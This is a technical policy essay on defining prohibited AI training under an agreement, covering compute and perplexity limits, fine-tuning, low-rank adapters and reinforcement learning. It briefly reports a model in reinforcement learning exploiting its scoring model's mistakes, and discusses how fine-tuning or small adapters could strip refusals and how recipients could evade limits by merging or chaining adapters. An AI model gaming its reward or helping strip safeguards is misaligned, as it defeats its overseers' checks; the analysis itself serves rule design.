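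That second provider might prefer a relative definition. In a study of how long training runs last, Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute at publication. An agreement could use a similar rule, but the parties would need compute figures for the leading models, which developers often keep secret. A newer flagship can also use less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did. A relative rule would also stop prohibiting some runs as the leaders move ahead, although a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028. Pilz and colleagues partly defend this approach, arguing that leaders can use their stronger models to prepare, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, since attack may be much easier than defence in biotechnology.

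The remaining option is to measure the model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, proposes limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a set of its own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 across these models.

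Perplexity reflects progress that a FLOP count misses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. A limit on compute alone would cover only the investment.

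Perplexity also suits an inference-only arrangement because the training program measures its prediction error, or loss, throughout a pretraining run. An inspector could stop the run when the loss reached a limit, without waiting for a finished model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

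There are other difficulties:

- Developers split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, and this lowers its perplexity per token without making its models any better.
- Developers could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and might stay on the permitted side of the limit.
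- Nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, as OpenAI itself stresses.

The first problem is the easiest to solve. Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data, using OpenAI's way of splitting text, and got a directly comparable result of 0.819. But a recipient still has to know whether a run is lawful before starting it. That favours a fixed FLOP limit with a set date for revising it. The provider could add a perplexity limit in case a run turns out more efficient than expected.

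### Continued pretraining

Suppose the ministry wants its 70-billion-weight model to handle the national language better and has collected 20 billion tokens of books, newspapers and official documents. The engineers feed in raw text and train all the weights to predict each next token, as in pretraining, but they start from a finished model, as in fine-tuning. The job takes 6 × 70 billion × 20 billion = 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 200 times the compute used for the ministry's fine-tune on clinical notes and 1/750 of the compute used for the original pretraining. A hundred H100s at rated speed would need about a day.

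A ban on "pretraining" would probably cover this job, but a ban on "training new models" might not. MIRI's draft treaty would class the job as post-training if the model is older than the treaty. The treaty would cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, which allows about 240 billion tokens on the 70-billion-weight model. The 20-billion-token job would also stay under the 10²² FLOP threshold at which monitoring begins, though 24 billion tokens would cross it.

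The main advantage of this kind of job is that it starts from a finished model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, cites work in which models adapted to a new language outperformed models trained on that language from scratch. The developers had mixed the new text with some of the original pretraining data, and much of what the adapted models had learned before carried over to the new language. Because the recipient benefits from that earlier training, the provider has reason not to judge the job by its own 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

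The survey gives the main risk as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it acquires new ones. *TFGN* (2026), which proposes a method to prevent this, gives an example without such a method, in which a model with 355 million weights was trained on six kinds of text, one after another. When it trained on Chinese, its perplexity on Chinese dropped from 98 to 4.7. But it became far worse at predicting English, with perplexity rising from 46 to 90 on English prose and from 12 to 42 on biomedical text. Its score on a test of common sense, where guessing scores 25%, fell much less, from 34.4% to 31.6%.

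*EvoLM* trained a billion-weight model on up to 50 billion more tokens from a mathematics collection. Its mathematics results improved up to about 32 billion tokens and levelled off by 42 billion, while its performance on general tasks gradually declined. The model scored 19.27% after 50 billion tokens of mathematics alone, but 21.01% when 8 billion of those tokens were replaced with ordinary web text.

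Forgetting is a poor safeguard against recipients improving a model much. The models studied are tiny, and *EvoLM*'s extra training came to nearly a third of the original pretraining data, while the ministry's 20 billion tokens are about 0.14 per cent of what its model was trained on. Forgetting also looks increasingly treatable. One remedy is to mix in old data, which recipients often don't have, but Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for a remedy that doesn't need any.

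Han and colleagues froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that forgetting was concentrated in the last layer, in the rows of numbers that produce each token's score. If a token never appears in the new text, every training step lowers its score slightly. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's adjustment by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which turns these small, steady reductions into full-sized changes. Editing those rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of what a model had forgotten, but the researchers think that changing one line of the optimiser could prevent much of the forgetting when the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary.

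### How full fine-tuning works

Full fine-tuning uses the same machinery on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. The ministry's engineers might proceed as follows:

1. They prepare examples of the behaviour they want, such as clinical notes paired with good summaries, and set some aside for testing.
2. They load the finished model and run a batch of notes through it. The program measures how badly the model predicts each token of the correct summaries, and usually ignores errors in predicting the notes themselves.
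3. The program adjusts all 70 billion weights as in pretraining, but typically in smaller steps, so that the model keeps most of what it knows.
4. The engineers repeat this for one or a few passes through the examples, check the model on the ones they set aside, and stop when it no longer improves.

Full fine-tuning produces a second complete model of the same size as the first. It takes little computation but a lot of memory. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser's records and a more precise copy of the weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, or at least fourteen H100s, whereas running it takes two. A provider that supplies single servers sized for inference makes ordinary full fine-tuning of such a model awkward, though a recipient with two eight-chip servers can do it. Low-rank adapters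 avoid most of this memory use by training far fewer numbers.

### What fine-tuning adds to a capable model

Tests on small models are weak evidence of how far fine-tuning can push a strong one. OpenAI ran a more relevant test in 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights and, by MIRI's estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in two areas: biology and chemistry, and cyberattacks. Even with OpenAI's own training system, the model did not reach the level the company calls "High" in either area. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version's results without such tuning.

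This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't turn any model into any other. A team with expertise that few recipients could match failed to get a strong open model to reach a specific threshold. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release against its own threshold, and the result applies only to that model. A stronger starting model might reach the threshold with the same fine-tuning, or without any. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

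OpenAI's perplexity figures, however, suggest that training after pretraining can transform a model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. His conclusion depends on a measure with known faults, since OpenAI changed how it splits text during that period and the test set is small. OpenAI's post-training also took far longer than 12 hours and included reinforcement learning on a scale that a health ministry would not attempt.

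OpenAI instead describes this history as one in which pretraining creates a model's abilities, and fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting draw them out. GPT-4 could already reason in steps to some extent, and later training made it do so routinely. This may be how models learn, but it does not help a provider much, because if nobody can use an ability until someone fine-tunes the model, the fine-tune in practice supplies that ability.

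### Small compute, small change

The usual case for permitting fine-tuning has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with pretraining.
2. The less compute a training run takes, the less it can change what a model is able to do.
3. A provider only needs to worry about changes made on its own chips.

From these it follows that a provider can let the ministry fine-tune its model without much thought.

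The first premise is true of the ministry's job, which takes 1/150,000 of the compute used for pretraining, but the definition of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that it's true of other jobs. MIRI's ceiling for post-training is about 2,400 times the compute the ministry's job takes, and 1/63 of the compute used to pretrain the model. Anyone who relies on the premise should write a compute limit into the permission.

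The second premise is the weak one. It seems plausible because of scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as developers use more compute to pretrain a model from random weights. MIRI lists the effect of post-training compute on capability as uncertain, and it might differ because post-training starts with a model that already has abilities. The 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the ministry's fine-tune would produce almost nothing useful from random weights, but applied to a finished model, they redirect abilities that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to create. The same number of operations could yield a better summary of a clinical note or something the provider would never have allowed, depending mostly on what the model had already learned and on the data in the new run.

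If the provider also counts the earlier compute, the ministry's fine-tune raises the total only from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 6.30004 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider can tell from that total that the model is powerful, but not whether the fine-tune made it more so.

Under the third premise, the capability a model already has from pretraining can count in the recipient's favour. If the model's weights are public, the ministry could have run the original model anyway, so the provider's chips contribute only the difference between the original and the new model. For a summariser of clinical notes, that difference is small and useful. If the provider supplied the weights, it is also responsible for the original model and should consider what anyone could turn it into with a modest amount of further training.

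That question is easier to answer once for each starting model than once for each job. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b is a template. A provider could have a skilled team try to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities and, if they stay below an agreed level, add the model to a list that recipients may fine-tune up to a fixed number of FLOP. The provider would need to repeat the test as training methods improve, and the test's reliability would depend on the team's skill. But the ministry could then run its 12-hour job without asking for approval, and the provider could focus its scrutiny on models that failed.

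## Low-rank adapters

Few recipients would choose to fine-tune all 70 billion weights. Engineers mostly adapt large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that they train while the model's own weights stay fixed. If an agreement counts learned numbers as weights wherever the recipient stores them, training an adapter is prohibited training. The ministry would need a named exception to the ban before it could train one.

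### How an adapter works

A model's layers consist mostly of matrices, rectangular tables of weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, as it is and adding the product of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. For an input x, the layer then produces

Wx + BAx

where it used to produce Wx. The engineers choose r, the adapter's rank.

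Suppose a rank-1 adapter has the column (1, 2, 3) as B and the row (1, 0, 2) as A. Their product is a table of nine numbers with the rows (1, 0, 2), (2, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 6). Six numbers can specify these nine only because every row is a multiple of A. A rank-16 adapter is the sum of sixteen such tables, so it can make more varied changes, but still far fewer than a program that sets each weight separately.

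The saving is large for large matrices. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix has 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 weights each, or 262,144 together, which is 0.39% of the full matrix. If the ministry's model consisted entirely of such matrices, its adapter would have about 273 million weights and take up about 550 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model.

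Before training, the program fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts only A and B. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because they thought the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank. In their tests on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough.

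The main practical benefit of an adapter is that training takes less memory. Only the 273 million new weights need 16 bytes each, which adds 4.4 gigabytes to the 140 that the frozen model already fills. Two H100s can hold that with a little room for intermediate results, whereas full fine-tuning takes fourteen or more. If the engineers compress the frozen weights to 4 bits, one H100 is enough. A provider therefore can't prevent this kind of fine-tuning by supplying servers sized for inference.

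### A third less compute

Training a rank-16 adapter takes about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, even though the adapter has 1/256 as many weights to train. Full fine-tuning takes 6N FLOP per token: 2N for the forward pass, 2N to pass the error back through every layer, and 2N to calculate how each weight affects the error. Adapter training skips only the last 2N, because the original weights are frozen, so it takes roughly 4N. It still has to pass the error back through every layer because an adapter in an early layer affects the answer only through all the later layers.

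Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company published in September 2025, derives this for a single square matrix. With d rows and d columns, and converted to FLOP per token:

- full fine-tuning takes 6d²;
- training an adapter of rank r takes 4d² + 12dr.

For d = 8,192 and r = 16, full training takes 403 million FLOP and the adapter takes 270 million, or 67% as much. Lowering the rank hardly reduces this, because the term containing r contributes less than 2 million FLOP.

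Adapters cut the ministry's job on 100 million tokens of clinical notes from 4.2 × 10¹⁹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or from twelve hours to eight on one H100 at rated speed. In practice, Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speed-up on GPT-3, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard software and the same batch size. A compute threshold treats the two methods almost alike, so an agreement meant to be more lenient towards adapters has to mention them by name.

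### Whether few weights mean a small change

A low-rank adapter can alter every weight in a matrix. For the example matrix, the program trains only 262,144 numbers, but they form two matrices whose product has 67.1 million entries, and this product is added to W. The low rank restricts the pattern of the changes. This weakens the argument for leniency, which assumes that few weights change and concludes that the model's capabilities change little and the risk is low.

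Researchers can test the middle step, from few weights to little capability, by training the same model with an adapter and with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a text classifier, among other models. Its smaller version, with 125 million weights, averaged 87.2 on a set of language tests with an adapter and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues objected that such tests are easy for modern models, and chose programming and mathematics instead. They trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on billions of tokens of raw text, as in continued pretraining, and separately on a smaller number of questions with worked answers. They searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for both adapters and full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved.

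| Training material | Test | Rank | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw code, up to 20 billion tokens | Python problems | 256 | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | School mathematics | 256 | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | Python problems | 16 | 35.8% | 49.7% |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | Python problems | 256 | 49.8% | 49.7% |
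| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | School mathematics | 256 | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The rank-16 figure is the score after four passes through the data. Adapters trained on raw text fell behind at every rank, and the gap grew with more data, but a large enough adapter caught up when trained on questions and answers. The ministry's pairs of notes and summaries resemble the question-and-answer data, and the two datasets are about the same size, with the ministry's at 100 million tokens.

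Thinking Machines tested when adapters match full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on one instruction-following data set and one reasoning data set, again searching for the best learning rate each time. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same prediction error. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks. Adapters also did worse when training used many examples per step or when the adapters covered only the attention layers, which compare each token with earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

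Thinking Machines attributes this to capacity. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and that memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. By these estimates, the ministry's rank-16 adapter could hold about 550 million bits. The ministry's clinical notes contain at most about 100 million, so rank 3 would be enough for them. The 20 billion tokens of books and newspapers in the national language would need a rank of nearly 600. If this explanation is right, limiting rank in effect limits how much a model can learn from one adapter. The limit is soft, because Thinking Machines found that an adapter past its capacity keeps learning, but less efficiently.

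These estimates are rough. A rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 40 million weights, which by the same arithmetic can store 80 million bits. That should be just enough for the 73 million tokens of programming questions, but the adapter scored far below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines itself regards how much capacity real tasks need as an open question.

Later tests on modest amounts of data mostly agree with it:

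- mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a repetition of the experiments on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, also found that adapters matched full fine-tuning when there was little data.
- Baseten (2025), a company that has a commercial interest in such services, tested a task much like the ministry's, writing up clinical consultations. With 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, ranks of 8 and above did as well as full fine-tuning, and ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.
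- *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason, reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition at rank 128. The competition has 30 problems, so the shortfall is less than one problem.
- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the methods at classifying prompts by safety, with 15 runs of each. Adapters averaged 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%.

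The exception is a study by Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 8 billion weights on conversations in which an agent follows a set procedure with branches, such as booking a trip or settling an insurance claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 200 new conversations per model from 1 to 5. On travel booking, adapters of ranks 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54 for carrying out the task, against 4.11 for full fine-tuning. On insurance claims, whose procedure has 55 steps, rank 128 scored 2.10 against 4.47. The gap was much smaller on Zoom technical support, at 4.14 against 4.50. On travel booking, every model with an adapter ended at least 95% of its conversations, but often by skipping questions or finishing too early.

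The adapters' deficit looks more like a fault in training than a lack of capacity. The travel data consisted of 1,912 short conversations, which should fit easily into the smallest adapter's 13 million weights, and the largest adapter did worst. Dennis and colleagues used a single learning rate for all adapters, and a rate that suits rank 16 may be too high for rank 128. They reply that the adapters had converged, but that doesn't show how well they would have done at another rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a better learning rate alone raised the adapters' score by 1.88 points and removed any sign of a deficit. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that fewer than 30% of 64 earlier studies of LoRA had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for ten versions of LoRA, the results came within 1–2% of each other.

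However, Thinking Machines compared its supervised runs by prediction error, and Dennis and colleagues expose a weakness in that evidence. Their rank-32 adapter predicted the words of unseen conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model but followed the procedure worse. A second judge, GPT-4.1, found smaller gaps in the same direction. If the ministry wanted a model to take patients through a long triage procedure, an adapter might not be enough.

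The argument for leniency fails on the narrow jobs that recipients are most likely to want, because an adapter with well under 1% of the weights can often change a model as much as full fine-tuning does. Removing a model's refusals is also a narrow change, so there is little reason to think it needs a large adapter. The evidence supports leniency only for training on large bodies of new text, from which a single adapter learns less than full fine-tuning does. These tests also used models that are small by current standards, and Biderman and colleagues left open whether the comparison changes with model size.

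Adapters tend to preserve more of a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning does. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% on tests of common sense and general science, while the rank-256 adapter version scored 61.7%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with adapters even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, but more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still measured a substantial loss with ordinary adapters. A provider worried about stronger models has no reason to welcome reduced forgetting, although the ministry would, because the recipient gets the new skill and keeps more of the old ones.

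### A file that a provider can register and withdraw

A better reason to treat adapters separately is that adapter training saves its changes in their own file. Full fine-tuning produces another 140-gigabyte model, with the ministry's changes spread throughout its weights. Adapter training produces a 550-megabyte file and leaves the original model untouched. For GPT-3, which took up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues got the adapter file down to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on only some of the matrices.

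Because an adapter is a separate file, a provider can regulate it as well as the training run. The ministry could register each adapter with the name of its original model, the data used to train it and the compute it took. The provider could load the adapter with the original model and check whether the pair still refuses what it should. It could also limit the adapter's size by capping its rank, which is the number of rows in A. If a problem came up later, the provider could remove the file and restore the tested original immediately.

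Keeping adapters separate is already common practice. Thinking Machines points out that one inference server can hold many of them in memory and apply different ones to different users' requests in the same batch. The ministry could run separate adapters for clinical notes, letters to patients and billing on a single copy of the model.

A 550-megabyte adapter file is easy to copy, and a recipient that has the original weights can keep using the adapter on other chips after the provider withdraws it. Withdrawal works properly only if the provider keeps the weights or controls the servers that run them.

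### Merging, stacking and training in series

A recipient can also merge the adapter into the model by calculating BA and adding it to W, which gives an ordinary model of the original size. Engineers do this routinely because the merged model runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that anyone who still has A and B can subtract BA again, but the merged model no longer contains a separate adapter file to register or remove. In a second post, Baseten (2025) describes exploring how to merge rank-1 adapters continuously into a model on the same chips that serve its users. A register of files could not keep up with continuous merging, so a rule based on registration has to forbid merging. The ministry would lose little, because common server software can run adapters unmerged.

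Stacking means using several adapters at once. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) lists methods that include adding the adapters' changes together and keeping the adapters separate, with a router to choose between them. Adding the changes can also add the ranks, so sixteen adapters of rank 16 can amount to one of rank 256. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), models tuned with adapters usually combined better than fully fine-tuned ones, but *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) cites evidence that simple merging works less well for adapters. The provider can't infer how a combination will behave from tests of its parts, and ten registered adapters allow 1,023 selections, more than anyone will test. The agreement could permit one adapter at a time and require the ministry to register any combination as a new adapter.

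Training adapters in series is the most serious of the three evasions, because it removes the limit on how much a model can learn. The recipient trains an adapter, merges it into the model, trains a new one on the merged model, and repeats. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) explains that after t adapters of rank r, the total change can have rank t × r. By the capacity estimate above, 37 adapters of rank 16 could take in the ministry's 20 billion tokens of national-language text, even though each adapter would comply with a rank limit meant to prevent such training.

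Developers can even pretrain this way. Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 23 billion tokens, mostly through a series of rank-128 adapters. It reached a perplexity of 17.27 (lower is better), compared with 16.83 for ordinary pretraining and 18.23 for a single adapter that was never merged and restarted. The method needed ordinary training first, which took up a third of the steps in the best run. Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating ReLoRA*, left out that opening phase. The series then did worse than ordinary training in models with 11 and 66 million weights, by a wider margin in the larger one, though they ran each model only once. Their result gives a provider little reassurance, because a recipient who starts from a finished model does not need to repeat the opening phase.

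The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also describes a method that replaces a model's matrices with products of thin matrices from the start of training. This method matched ordinary pretraining for a model with about a billion weights. It involves no adapter, because there is no frozen model beside it, but an exemption for "low-rank training" would still cover it. The exemption should therefore require a fixed, named original model.

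### Three possible rules

Exempting all adapters would be the simplest rule to write, but also the easiest to abuse, because the word "adapter" implies no limit on size. For the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, an adapter of rank 4,096 has as many weights as the matrix itself, and Hu and colleagues note that at full rank the method can make roughly any change that full fine-tuning can. By repeatedly merging an adapter into the model and starting a new one, a developer could use the exemption for continued pretraining and, in principle, much of pretraining.

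A narrower carve-out could exempt registered adapters on these terms:

- The adapter belongs to an original model that the provider has tested and approved for fine-tuning.
- The recipient keeps it as a separate file and uses one at a time.
- Its rank is at most 64.
- The training behind it took at most 10²⁰ FLOP, including the training of any earlier adapter it started from.

With these illustrative numbers, the ministry's clinical job takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well under the limit of 10²⁰. The national-language job would take 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 56 times the limit, however many adapters the engineers split it into. If the ministry retrains from scratch every month and deletes the old adapter, each new adapter has its own full allowance, because nothing carries over from the previous one.

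The compute limit restricts training more than the rank limit does. On this model, 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train on about 360 million tokens, and by the capacity estimate a rank-16 adapter could absorb that many. A provider can therefore set a high rank limit, which helps recipients whose tasks need more than rank 16. At rank 256, the adapter file would still be only a sixteenth of the size of the model.

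The third possibility is to apply the same rule to adapters as to any other fine-tuning. This fits the experiments best, since the two methods often produce equally capable models, and it avoids disputes about what counts as an adapter. If the agreement already lets recipients fine-tune approved models up to a fixed number of FLOP, the ministry needs no special permission for its adapter. But the ministry then has no reason to keep its changes in a separate file, and the provider loses an easy way to test and reverse them.

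A provider could combine the last two by setting one compute limit for all fine-tuning and asking for less paperwork when the recipient registers an adapter and leaves it unmerged. If the provider is mainly worried about safeguards, it should still test every file before use, whatever the rank. Preferably, it should also run the adapter on its own servers, where it can be sure the file in use is the one it tested.

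## Reinforcement learning on small models

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the text it learns from, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning engineers supply it. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason at length, and some have done so cheaply with models of one or two billion weights. A provider that generally forbids training might still consider exempting such small jobs.

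### One training step

Suppose the health ministry wants a model with 7 billion weights to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. The engineers have 10,000 questions with known answers. They might use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, called rollouts, to the same question.
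2. A checking program gives each rollout a reward, here 1 for the right dose and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program calculates each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it did than the group's average.
4. Using a backward pass, the program shifts the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

For a rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

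A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four rollouts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are right, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

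For each token in a rollout, the program then tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.26, ρ is 1.3. With ε set to 0.2, the clip function treats any ratio above 1.2 as 1.2, so raising a good token's probability further in that step doesn't increase the objective. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that.

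An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well each rollout should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers often generate far more rollouts per question with GRPO, because it compares each one only with the others in its group. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 64 per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for its later reasoning models.

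The model gets better at whatever the checker rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes simple checkers that compare a final answer with the correct one or run a program on test cases. Where no exact answer exists, engineers can train another model to score the answers, but the model in training may learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. This happened at DeepSeek, where the scores rose while the model got worse at programming contests. The ministry can check a dose exactly but not the quality of a clinical summary, so reinforcement learning suits fewer of its tasks than fine-tuning does.

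### How compute divides between rollouts and updates

Weight updates take more operations than rollouts do. Generating each token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so rollouts account for a quarter of the total. (The penalty term D adds another forward pass, through the reference copy.) Rollouts nevertheless use most of the chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes runs on 80 chips in which 64 generated rollouts and only 16 updated the weights.

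The two counts differ because the model generates a rollout one token at a time. The chips have to fetch the weights from memory for every token, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. An update processes all the tokens of a finished rollout together, which keeps the chips busier.

A rough estimate from the figures in Khatri and colleagues' paper is that their chips did only about 6% of the operations they could have done at rated speed. A typical step on their model with 8 billion weights used 768 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each, including the question, which comes to at most 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 8N FLOP per token. About 1,000 such steps took 1,500 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, each with about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100. An estimate of such a run's FLOP based on its chip-hours may therefore be more than ten times too high.

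A definition of prohibited training has to state whether it counts rollouts, the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning. Suppose an agreement limits a job to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a ministry trains its 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of rollouts. The updates take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the rollouts 1.4 × 10²⁰, so the job is lawful only if the rollouts don't count. The ministry could argue that writing rollouts is inference, which is correct as a description of the arithmetic. Excluding rollouts leaves out even more compute if the program writes a hundred attempts and trains only on the best, because writing then takes about 33 times as much compute as updating. If the aim is to limit how far a model can improve, the agreement should count every rollout written for the training run, including those the program discards.

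### Results on models of 1 to 10 billion weights

Most published tests use mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. The table gives each model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, as its developers measured them. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH is a larger set of competition problems.

| Model | Weights | Chip-hours | Cost | Test | Before | After |
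| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 | AIME 2024 | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| Tina, best version | 1.5 billion | About 8 (L40S) | $9, including tests | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeekMath | 7 billion | Not given | Not given | MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on about 40,000 mathematics problems. According to its model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, each step used 128 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem at first and 16 later. To save compute, the developers first limited rollouts to about 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later to 24,000. On one competition, the finished model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, which scored 40.0%.

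Training a small model can take more compute than fine-tuning a much larger one. DeepScaleR used 3,800 A100-hours, equal to about 1,200 H100-hours at rated speed. That is a hundred times what the ministry used to fine-tune a model almost fifty times larger. Measured in operations, the gap is at most about tenfold, since the run would have taken about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP if every rollout had reached its maximum length.

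In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) started from the same model as DeepScaleR but trained only low-rank adapters, on two L40S chips. They trained their best version on 7,000 problems. In their own tests, DeepScaleR scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 instead of 43.1%. Across six tests of mathematics and science, the starting model averaged 41.2%, DeepScaleR 48.7% and the best Tina model 50.6%.

The nine-dollar result is real, but it looks better than it is. The gain on AIME from 23.3% to 43.3% is only six more problems out of 30. Wang and colleagues also saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one that did best on the tests, which favours versions that scored well by chance. All their experiments together cost $526, which is still very little.

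Neither price includes the work that produced the starting model. DeepSeek had made that model by training a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from DeepSeek-R1, its own large reasoning model. Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning directly, even on a model with 1.5 billion weights, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours. They needed about an eighteenth of that because they kept the early rollouts short and started from a model already trained on R1's answers.

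### Copying a stronger model's answers

DeepSeek made its small reasoning models by distillation, with no reinforcement learning on the small models themselves. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them with worked reasoning, and fine-tuned six existing models on them for two or three passes. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek got better small models this way than from its own attempts to train them directly with reinforcement learning.

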